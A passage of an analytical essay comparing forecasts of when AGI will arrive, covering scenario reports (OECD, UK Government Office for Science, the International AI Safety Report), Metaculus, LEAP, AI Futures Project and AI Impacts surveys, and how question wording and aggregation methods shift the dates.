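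The method is a literature review with several rounds of comment. More than 30 writers summarised existing research and sent early drafts to specialists. They then sent a combined draft to senior researchers, civil society groups, AI companies (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and a panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over how to use the comments.

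Bengio and colleagues write that, through 2030, "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically". They don't give a date for AGI or a probability for any of these paths.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes the possible paths in more detail. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) developed four scenarios using expert advice and the OECD's trial indicators of AI capability. Bengio's team included the scenarios in its report and called all four plausible.

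| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Possible cause | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | larger training runs bring smaller gains, or investment falls | passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | a useful assistant that remembers and corrects errors, but can't robustly learn new skills | existing methods only partly overcome their limits | antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
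| Progress continues | an expert collaborator that completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer | computing power and data keep growing, and methods improve | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, though robots mostly lag behind | major breakthroughs, with AI speeding up its own development | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

Only the last scenario would meet most definitions of AGI.

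### What "plausible" leaves open

Two people can agree that all four scenarios are plausible and still give dates for AGI twenty years apart. Suppose Ana and Ben make their forecasts at the start of 2027, and both treat the last scenario as AGI by the end of 2030.

| | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | spring 2050 |
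| Ben | 5% | 10% | 15% | 70% | November 2029 |

Ben spreads his 70% evenly over four years, or 17.5 percentage points a year, so he reaches 50% after about 2.9 years. Ana reaches only 10% by the end of 2030. After that, she gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. Her probability that it hasn't arrived takes another 19.3 years to fall from 90% to 50% (0.9 × 0.97^19.3 ≈ 0.5).

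The scenario range includes what Ana and Ben agree on but omits the probabilities they disagree about. If "plausible" means a chance of at least 5%, someone who accepts all four scenarios could put the chance of AGI by 2030 anywhere from 5% to 85%. An executive whose median date is 2028 could also accept them, so the report isn't evidence for or against that date.

It does conflict with more extreme views. Musk's "100%" certainty that AI will surpass all humans combined by 2030 rules out a stall. By contrast, a curve that roughly fits the LEAP panel's median answers gives only about a 2% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Someone with that view might not consider the last scenario plausible, although LEAP's definition of AGI is more demanding.

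### The UK's scenarios and tests

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, comes closer to giving a date. The office, which advises ministers, wrote five scenarios so that officials could test policies against them. In one, "Transformation Economy", AI can automate most of a remote worker's tasks from 2029 onwards. In another, "Take-Off", the leading systems outperform expert humans "at virtually all cognitive tasks" from the same year.

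Neither sentence is a government forecast of AGI by 2029, though a newspaper could easily present either one that way. The office says that the scenarios "are not predictions" and that estimating their likelihood is outside the report's scope. The document also carries the label "not a statement of government policy".

AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one, but these proportions aren't estimates of likelihood either. For its first set, in 2023, the office took advice from more than 70 experts and chose five major uncertainties with two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, and the experts voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. The 2026 update follows broadly the same method with six uncertainties. If the experts had wanted a second take-off scenario to illustrate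 a different risk, the share of take-off scenarios would have doubled even if none of them thought take-off was more likely.

How many of the five scenarios include AGI also depends on the definition. In the two middle scenarios, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. That would satisfy a loose definition of AGI, so three of the five would include AGI by about 2030. Only Take-Off might qualify under Hassabis's stricter standard.

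In the OECD's slowest scenario, AI capabilities are largely unchanged in 2030, but the Government Office for Science has no such scenario. Even its lowest capability score means systems "substantially more capable than those available today", and in both of its slow scenarios progress slows only after 2028. By 2030, AI in both scenarios writes nearly all code and outperforms experts at software engineering, though people remain better at open-ended work and strategy. One of the office's key findings is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", which is much firmer wording than "plausible".

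The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarises two years of its own tests of AI models in areas such as cyber security, biology and autonomous behaviour. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the aim is to show what the most advanced systems "can and cannot currently do". Such tests can show that a forecast has already come true or that a trend has changed. Anyone who wants to derive a date for AGI from them still has to decide which test results would amount to AGI and how long the trend will last.

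### Stanford's AI100 panel

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is an academic project based at Stanford. Every five years its standing committee recruits a new panel to answer the same set of questions about AI. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the latest panel of 12, which published its report on 10 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

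None of the AI100 panel's 12 main conclusions, which Smith (2026) lists in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, gives a date or probability for AGI. In the last, which comes closest, the panel notes that few people in 2021 predicted where AI would be today, and adds that if the current pace continues, "we should expect the next five years to surprise us just as much". This leaves open the possibility of AGI by 2031, but the panel doesn't say how likely the pace is to continue.

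The panel also concludes that scaling, the use of ever more computing power and data, is running into constraints. The Next Web's headline was that scaling "is running out of road", but the panel expects AI progress to continue, with a shift towards better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. An executive who expects AGI in 2029 could agree with both points.

The panel is more sceptical about economic effects, which matter more for transformative AI than for AGI. According to Constantin, it writes that "AI is not yet paying its way" and that AI's effect doesn't show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. This is decent evidence that transformative AI hasn't arrived, but weaker evidence about when it will, because companies build data centres before they earn anything from them.

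### Does the breadth come from the evidence or from the need to agree?

These ranges may be so wide because nobody knows enough to narrow them. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers can't reliably predict when AI systems will gain particular capabilities, or when adding computing power will stop helping. They also cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, though the true figure could be anywhere from two to six. Over four years, twofold annual gains multiply to 16 and sixfold gains to nearly 1,300, so a forecast for 2030 that reflects this uncertainty has to be wide.

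Individual forecasters, who don't need anyone's agreement, also give wide ranges. Eli Lifland's 80% range for an AI that can automate coding runs from 2027 to 2070. Six authors wrote the OECD scenarios in a working paper that doesn't represent the official views of the OECD or its members, so the scenarios were already broad before Bengio's reviewers saw them.

The other explanation is that a vague statement is easier to agree on. The senior advisers to Bengio's report include Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a "normal technology" and will spread slowly. Both could accept that a plateau and a dramatic acceleration are plausible, but would be unlikely to agree on a median date. The advisers and national nominees don't have to sign the report, and the writers can overrule them, but a report that half its advisers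 disowned would be much less useful to governments.

Bengio's team also quotes other people's probabilities, including forecasters' estimates of how likely AI research is to speed up sharply. The team could presumably have asked a similar group how likely each of the four OECD scenarios was. The answers would vary because of deep uncertainty, but even someone very uncertain could give each scenario 25%.

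The Government Office for Science leaves out probabilities on principle. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. A precise figure might also lead officials to prepare only for the most likely future.

But officials can't avoid probabilities altogether. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and prevents £10 billion of damage, but only in the Take-Off scenario. On a simple cost-benefit test, it is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 10%. The scenario can show what the safeguard would do, but someone still has to guess whether the chance is above 10%.

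Climate reports suggest that governments can agree on probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a chance of at least 66%, even though its member governments must approve its summaries line by line. It uses such terms for how the climate would respond to a given level of emissions, but doesn't give probabilities for the emissions scenarios, which depend on human choices. AI progress depends both on human choices, because investors and governments can slow it down, and on how well the next methods will work, which nobody knows.

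The wide ranges probably reflect the evidence, since people working alone give equally wide ones. The missing probabilities look more like a choice of method, which the need for agreement may have made more attractive.

### When the evidence closed

These reports also take time to write and review, so their evidence is older than their publication dates suggest.

| Report | Newest evidence | Published | Delay |
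|---|---|---|---|
| UK scenarios, first set | 2023 | April 2025 | at least 15 months |
| AI Security Institute's trends report | about autumn 2025 | December 2025 | a month or two |
| International AI Safety Report and OECD scenarios | about the end of 2025 | February 2026 | a month or more |
| UK scenarios, second set | February 2026 | June 2026 | about four months |

The last three reports came out before GPT-6 Astra. The AI100 report came out two months after that model, but a panel report takes months to write, and this one warns that it "will be out of date by the time you read it".

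Bengio and colleagues report that AI could complete software tasks that take people 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate, and that the length of these tasks had been doubling about every seven months. If progress were to "continue at current rates", reaching tasks that take a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) would take 8.4 doublings, or 59 months, until around the end of 2030. This fits the month-long tasks in the OECD's "Progress continues" scenario almost exactly.

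The Government Office for Science cites newer METR figures on the length of tasks AI can complete about 50% of the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. At that pace, AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2027.

The two dates aren't strictly comparable, because a 50% success rate is an easier standard to meet and a pace calculated from two points can be misleading. The office also cautions that METR's software tasks don't directly measure messier work. Even so, the difference of nearly four years suggests that the OECD's "Progress continues" scenario may now describe a marked slowdown, at least in software.

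## Who changed their dates after 2023

The gap between company heads and everyone else has narrowed since 2022, mostly because outsiders moved their dates earlier. Some executives were already naming years around 2028 before ChatGPT came out, and many still do. Outsiders changed their dates by very different amounts, and the groups with the longest records made most of their changes before the end of 2023.

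### Researchers stood still, then jumped

AI researchers hardly changed their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) between 2016 and 2022. They gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the first AI Impacts survey, and by 2059 in the summer 2022 survey (AI Impacts later gave the 2022 figure as 2060). Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, describes this as a timeline about eight years shorter, because the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37. But six of those eight years were the time between the surveys. Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found a similar forecast in late 2019, when researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every or almost every task that humans can by 2060.

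The October 2023 survey put high-level machine intelligence at 2047, 13 years earlier than the survey fourteen months before. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts had also invited authors from six venues instead of two, which could have shifted the dates by itself. But authors from the old and new venues gave similar answers, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the questions were almost identical, so most of the shift probably reflected a real change in researchers' views.

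ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys. The researchers' shorter-range answers suggest that they still didn't fully know what existing models could do. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code around 2027. The next year they moved that date to 2025, although 80,000 Hours thinks AI could perhaps already do it in 2023.

The HLMI date probably moved earlier again in the late 2024 survey, so 2047 is best read as an upper limit on researchers' estimate in early 2025.

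### Metaculus fell, rose and fell again

Metaculus users have been forecasting the same "general AI" system, including the robot that assembles a model car, since 2020.

| When | 25% date | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | about 2070 |
| around spring 2022 | – | mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | – | 2040 |
| around spring 2023 | – | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2031 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 |
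| mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 |

Metaculus's forecast had already fallen by about 17 of the 26 years by the end of October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, which is the usual explanation for the fall. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the source for the two spring figures, credits recent advances in language models more generally, and the dates support that explanation. The fall could have started with Google's announcement of its PaLM language model in April 2022, or with DeepMind's announcement in May of Gato, a single model that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm.

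Some of the change may also come from new forecasters joining. In early 2020, only about 20 people had forecast an answer to the site's easier question, about "weakly general" AI, and their date was 2050. By 2023 there were 747 forecasters, and their date was January 2026.

That date has since passed, and the forecast for weakly general AI is now September 2027. The forecast for general AI is less than a year from where it was in spring 2023, though it moved a good deal in between.

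Much of the two-year rise during 2025 could be due to time passing rather than a loss of confidence in AI progress. A lognormal curve through the December 2024 figures gives general AI about an 11% chance of arriving in the 14 months to February 2026. Its failure to arrive in that period would by itself move the median about 1.4 years later and the 25% date about one year later. That leaves about half a year of the rise in the median, and a year of the rise in the 25% date, for disappointing news to explain.

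The fall in the first half of 2026 is harder to explain away. The median moved more than two years earlier in about five months, even though the passage of time alone would have made it later.

### The expert panel moved a little

The LEAP panel first gave a date for AGI in spring 2026, so there is no earlier date to compare. Its members have, however, forecast twice where AI will rank in 2040 on the ten-level Technological Richter Scale. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part in both summer 2025 and April and May 2026.

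| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to one expert in five moving up a whole level while the rest stay put. Among the actual participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than a level, 11% lowered it by more than a level, and 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

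The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the likeliest level. By spring 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century".

These changes are in the same direction as those on Metaculus, but they can't be converted into years. Someone could raise her forecast of AI's impact because she thinks AGI will come sooner, or because she now expects businesses to adopt AI more quickly.

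The researchers' 2047 from 2023 and the LEAP experts' 2050 don't show that expert forecasts stayed the same for three years, because the two surveys asked different people about different events. Those differences could easily hide a change of several years in either direction.

### Modellers reversed themselves within months

At the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland publish their forecasts for the Automated Coder.

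| | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland's median | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Distance between them | just over 2 years | 2 years | just over 2 years |

Both men had moved their forecasts later during 2025. Lifland's earlier median for a "superhuman coder", a similar but slightly harder milestone, was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project. He then added about two years to his forecast, but by August 2026 he had returned to roughly where he started.

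Kokotajlo and colleagues give several reasons for the move in early 2026. METR had revised its measurements of the software tasks that AI can complete, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time it takes the length of those tasks to double, from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered his threshold for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one. The group was also struck by sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reached an annualised $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

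A simplified calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's two changes mattered. In April 2026, AI had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people about 1.5 hours. Reaching the earlier target of three working years, or about 6,000 hours, requires 12 doublings. These would take 66 months at 5.5 months per doubling, or 48 months at four. Lowering the target to one year removes 1.6 doublings and cuts the total to about 42 months. About three-quarters of the 24-month reduction therefore comes from the faster trend, which rests on METR's data, and a quarter from a judgement about how capable an Automated Coder has to be. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half instead of two years because the full model also lets progress accelerate.

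The August figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the group only began explicitly assuming no deliberate slowdown that month. Some members had already assumed this, but for any who hadn't, the assumption makes their dates earlier even if their view of the technology hasn't changed. In November the group moved its dates earlier again, largely because of a METR report, and it now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

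### The early 2025 snapshot

80,000 Hours compared five groups in early 2025 by the date at which each gave AGI a 25% chance.

| Group | 25% date | When they answered | Years after company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | 2026 | January 2025 | – |
| Metaculus | 2027 | January 2025 | 1 |
| Samotsvety | about 2029 | January 2023 | 3 |
| AI researchers | about 2032 | October 2023 | 6 |
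| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2047 | 2022 | 21 |

Only the first two rows date from 2025, so part of the spread reflects when people answered.

Some groups also look closer to the executives on the 25% date than on the 50% date. The researchers' 25% date is six years later than the company leaders', but their 50% date is another 15 years after that. Many researchers evidently thought AGI might come soon but didn't think it probable.

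The leaders' row is the least certain. Another 80,000 Hours summary says they expect AGI in two to five years, which from January 2025 means 2027 to 2030. The 2026 in the table is presumably 80,000 Hours' estimate of the early end of what they expect.

### The gap at three dates

Measuring the gap over time requires an estimate of what executives forecast in 2022, when nobody was surveying them. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind is a useful guide because he has centred his forecast on about 2028 since at least 2011, and he gave the same year in 2025. Elon Musk wrote in May 2022 that he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. The dates that Sam Altman gave in early 2025, and that Musk and Demis Hassabis gave in autumn 2026, are also within about a year of 2028. That year can therefore serve as the executives' forecast for 2022, early 2025 and autumn 2026.

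The table shows each group's 50% date and, in brackets, how many calendar years it falls after 2028.

| Group and event | 2022 | Early 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | 2040 (12) | 2031 (3) | 2030 (2) |
| AI researchers, HLMI | 2060 (32) | 2047 or earlier (at most 19) | – |
| Superforecasters, four-test system, then LEAP's AGI | 2060 (32) | – | 2047 (19) |
| LEAP experts, AGI | – | – | 2050 (22) |

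The "late 2026" figures are the newest for each group, but they date from April to July, before GPT-6 Astra. The LEAP dates are also conditional on AGI arriving this century. Without that condition, the gap is about 25 years for superforecasters and 29 for experts.

The superforecasters' row is decent evidence that superforecasters now expect AGI sooner, even though it combines forecasts of two different events by two different groups. LEAP's definition is harder to meet than the four tests in the 2022 tournament, yet LEAP's date is earlier, even after allowing for the chance that AGI never arrives.

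Holding the executives' date at 2028 necessarily attributes all of the narrowing to outsiders. Using one executive's actual dates gives a fairer split. Musk's date was 2029 in 2022, 2026 in early 2025 and 2028 in late 2026, and his gap with Metaculus at those times was 11, five and two years. Between 2022 and early 2025, Metaculus moved nine years towards him while he moved three years away. Between early 2025 and late 2026, the gap closed by three years, two of them because Musk moved later.

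The result for the second period is different if Hassabis is the executive used. The middle of his range stayed in 2029, so the gap between him and Metaculus narrowed from two years to one because Metaculus changed its date. Between 2022 and early 2025, outsiders changed their dates more than the executives did, whichever executive is used. Since then, both sides have changed so little that which one changed more depends on the executive chosen.

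Measuring the gap between forecasts in calendar years may also exaggerate how much views have converged. In comments on the group's August update, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo and Lifland were growing further apart as measured by the ratio of their expected waits. Lifland replied that the ratio was a poor measure, because dates one day and ten days away would call for much the same action. He thought the difference in years was wrong too, and that a good measure would lie between the two (Lifland and colleagues).

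Measured by the ratio of waiting times, AI researchers have barely moved closer to the executives. In mid-2022 they expected to wait about six times as long as someone whose date was 2028, and in October 2023 about five times as long. Metaculus users expected to wait about three times as long in October 2022, just under twice as long in December 2024, and slightly over twice as long in mid-2026. The LEAP experts expected to wait about eleven times as long.

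On either measure, the gap has narrowed unevenly. Metaculus users are within a few years of the company heads, and Kokotajlo's forecast is now in line with the heads' own. According to the same reader, in August Kokotajlo's median for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was less than two and a half years away, or before about February 2029, which is inside Hassabis's range of late 2028 to late 2029. The median LEAP expert still forecasts mid-century.

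### Shared evidence or copying

Forecasters who follow AI closely have tended to shift their dates in the same direction at about the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 forecasters and groups, including Kokotajlo, Dario Amodei and Metaculus, using roughly the same definition of AGI. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several, including Amodei, moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

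FutureSearch links these turns to whichever companies were leading at the time: first OpenAI with ChatGPT, then xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini, then Anthropic. The explanation is loose, and its author admits stretching the definition for some forecasters and rounding their dates to four points in time. But the pattern is what we would expect if the forecasters were all responding to the same releases.

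It is also what we would expect if they were copying each other. The distance between forecasters helps distinguish the two explanations. People who copy each other should draw closer together, while people who apply the same news to different assumptions can move in parallel. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and know each other's numbers, yet they have stayed about two years apart through two rounds of revisions. That is good evidence against simple copying, at least between them. Convergence would be a weaker sign of copying, because strong evidence can also bring forecasters together.

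The AI Impacts surveys are separate evidence that people changed their minds because of the news itself. Thousands of researchers answered in 2023, and only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines (AI Impacts). Probably few of them followed Metaculus, but their forecasts moved in the same direction as its forecasts over much the same period.

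Some forecasters openly defer to others. In August, Kokotajlo read Anthropic's staff surveys as suggesting that the speed-up from AI coding tools (minus one) was doubling about every 3.5 months. He used five months instead, partly out of respect for Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the pace was slower. In the group's simple model, this change delays the Automated Coder by about six months, moving the forecast away from the companies' figures.

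Company opinion can also influence outside forecasts. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to company researchers who kept saying that AI would soon automate AI research. They argued that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be some evidence for it. The argument is sound, but it means that part of the agreement between modellers and companies comes from counting the companies' opinion twice.

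Copying executives can't explain much of the change in the Metaculus forecast. Its largest shift toward an earlier date came in 2022, when few company heads were giving dates, and in 2025 it moved away from 2028.

Neither explanation accounts for the broad panel staying near mid-century, since its members could read about the same models and forecasts. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, suggests where views diverge. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development itself. They disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that progress would become explosive.

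Better coding models therefore affect people's dates very differently. Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder to speed up the remaining research, so if it arrives earlier, he expects every later milestone earlier too. The median LEAP expert expects AGI about twenty years after AI can manage day-long programming tasks. If AI managed them two years earlier than she expected and she changed nothing else, her date for AGI would move only from 2050 to 2048.

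## Experiments with question wording: how far definitions explain the gap

The AI Impacts surveys give the best evidence on how much wording matters, because random groups of researchers answered different questions in the same month.

### Tasks and occupations

In October 2023, 1,714 researchers forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined in terms of tasks, and another 774 forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), which is defined in terms of occupations. The two events are nearly equivalent, but the combined forecasts for them have been more than sixty years apart in all three survey rounds that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers.

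| Survey | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each person saw only one of the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The survey team says it doesn't know what causes the difference, but it points out that other things varied besides the definitions.

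Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption probably explains at most a small part of the difference. Adamczewski calculates that the HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110. For the 50% date to move to 2110 without that assumption, respondents would have to see a 37.5% chance of a disaster that stopped AI for good (62.5% of 80% is 50%), and few researchers are likely to put the chance that high.

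The questions that came just before may matter more. The FAOL group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, three of which involve physical work. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for it too. They were therefore already thinking of the hardest job to automate when they reached the FAOL question. The HLMI group went straight to "every task" and may have pictured typical tasks.

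Including the hardest few per cent of tasks in a definition can add decades to a forecast. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years.

Researchers don't seem to pay much attention to the word "every" in survey questions. In the 2019 survey *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues asked about "every or almost every task" and got a 50% date of 2060, almost the same as AI Impacts got for "every task" in 2016 and 2022. If respondents had taken the definitions literally, the looser one should have produced an earlier date.

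Some people may also think the two events really are different. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the first LEAP paper, called the equivalence of tasks and occupations "reasonably disputed" in a reply to Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). For example, someone might think a machine could do each of a head teacher's tasks but not do the whole job. That could justify some delay, though it's hard to see how it could justify 69 years.

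### Asking for a date or a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer, asking half of each group for dates and the other half for probabilities. The 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away, in 2040, when respondents gave dates, and 34 years away, in 2057, when they gave probabilities. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The effect is easy to see in the median raw answers, which Adamczewski published.

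| Event | People who gave dates | People who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% in 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 50% in 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

The median researcher's estimate of the chance that machines could do all human work by 2043 was 50%, 30% or 2%, depending on the question. Wording also affected answers about a single occupation. Researchers asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when that chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

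The median answers for HLMI are suspiciously round. They were 5, 20 and 50 years among people who gave dates, and 10%, 30% and 50% among people who gave probabilities. Many respondents may have had no settled forecast and picked numbers that looked reasonable next to the ones in the question.

Journalists nearly always ask executives *when* AGI will arrive, and questions worded that way produce earlier answers. It is therefore fairer to compare an executive's date with 2040 than with 2047, which narrows the gap by seven years before any adjustment for differing definitions.

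The survey also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress, without any acceleration, gave a median of 19 more years. This is close to the direct forecasts for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL, which is some reason to trust the HLMI answers more.

### Curves and averages

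The analysts' choices also affect the headline date. Adamczewski tested two of them: which curve to fit to each person's answers, and how to combine the curves.

The gamma curves that AI Impacts used often can't match all three of a person's answers. But when Adamczewski switched to curves that can, the group's forecast hardly changed, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

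Combining the curves is harder because a few people gave very distant dates, which distort a simple average. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, and for FAOL it was about 784,000 years. AI Impacts instead averages the probabilities for each year, which stops those answers from dominating. Adamczewski takes the median, though he rates his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low".

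| Summary of the 2023 answers | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average curve | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average curve (Adamczewski's recalculation) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled row has an earlier 80% date than HLMI alone, even though half its weight comes from people who gave much later dates. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the doubters are, while an average curve can't reach 80% until many of them also assign a high probability. The median also gives later dates at low probabilities, where a few people who expect AI very soon raise the average curve.

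For FAOL, neither method describes a typical researcher. When Adamczewski plotted the chances respondents gave for 2080 and 2100, he found one cluster near zero and another near 100%. An average of 50% would therefore mostly reflect the relative sizes of the two clusters.

He recommends pooling the two questions because readers will otherwise choose whichever date suits them. Of the 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. Most people therefore see the earlier date, the one for HLMI. If an executive expects AGI in 2028, the researchers' date is 19 years later by the HLMI question and 88 years later by the FAOL question.

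### Percentages and odds

Answer format can matter even more for small probabilities. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, published a test in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. According to Bouchard, the median was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

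Murphy replied that this shows a problem with measuring very low probabilities, not a typical framing effect. The 2023 AI Impacts survey partly supports him. AI Impacts asked about extinction in three wordings, always as a percentage, and reports medians of 5%, 10% and 5%. The answers weren't fully coherent, though, because the median was higher for extinction caused by a failure to control AI (10%) than for extinction caused by AI in any way (5%), which should be at least as likely.

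Asking forecasters for dates rather than odds has fairly little effect on their 50% date. It has more effect on the chance that a sceptical panel gives to AGI by 2030, because that chance is small. A curve fitted to the LEAP panel's dates gives about 2%, but its members might have given a noticeably different number if the institute had asked for odds.

### Matching the executives' definitions

The table pairs each of four statements by company leaders with the closest question that someone else has answered. The first gap is the number of years between the leader's date and the researchers' date of 2047, which people most often quote against the executives. Researchers probably gave earlier dates in AI Impacts' 2024 round, so these first gaps are likely too large for statements made since then.

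| Statement | Closest question | Gap to 2047 | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024: powerful AI "as early as 2026" | researchers' 10% date for HLMI, 2027 | 21 years | 1 year |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI by early 2027 | Metaculus on general AI in December 2024, 2031 | 20 years | 4 years |
| Altman, 2025: automated AI researcher by March 2028 | AI Futures Project on a superhuman AI researcher, 2027 | 19 years | none |
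| Hassabis, October 2026: all human cognitive abilities by about spring 2029 | LEAP experts on AGI, 2050 | 18 years | 21 years |

Matching works most clearly for Amodei's remark. Comparing it with the researchers' 10% date instead of their median closes 20 years of the 21-year gap, and both dates come from the same researchers answering the same question. This correction doesn't apply to Anthropic's later prediction, which used "will".

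The gap also nearly disappears in the next two rows, but these use different forecasters as well as a different question. For Altman's target, the matching forecast comes from Lifland and colleagues, who in November 2026 all expected a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. The LEAP experts would almost certainly give a later date, because their median date for AI that can reliably do *one day* of programming was 2030, and replacing a company's researchers is much harder.

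The match for Anthropic has the same weakness. Metaculus users and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave dates twenty years apart for very similar systems, so the switch from researchers to Metaculus users could account for the whole reduction in the gap.

The gap between Hassabis and independent assessors is larger when his forecast is compared with LEAP's question, which matches his definition better than HLMI does. His definition covers cognitive abilities and LEAP's covers non-physical work, while HLMI also includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery. LEAP's question should therefore give an earlier date than HLMI, but it gives a later one.

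### What each difference is worth

The comparison between Hassabis and the LEAP experts is the most useful one to take apart, because both forecasts are from 2026.

*Physical tasks* explain none of the 21-year gap, since neither definition requires them. They could explain part of a gap measured from HLMI, but probably not much of it for people who expect fast progress. Metaculus users expect general AI, which must be able to assemble a model car, only about three years after weakly general AI, which doesn't have to, and the two questions differ in other ways.

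*The cost limit* might explain two to four years. LEAP's definition of AGI includes a cost limit of five times that of human labour, while Hassabis's has no limit. If the first system with the required abilities costs 100 times as much as a person, its cost must fall twentyfold to meet LEAP's limit. That would take 2.7 years (log 20 ÷ log 3) if costs fall about threefold a year, the rate at which algorithms are thought to improve. It would take 4.3 years at twofold a year and 1.7 years at sixfold.

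*Deployment* might add another year or two, because LEAP's AGI has to be on sale and most of the panel has to agree that it exists. This delay could grow, since 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. The deployment and cost delays overlap, because a company might hold a system back until it is cheap enough to sell. Together they probably add no more than about five years.

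*The percentile* could matter most, but it depends on what Hassabis meant.

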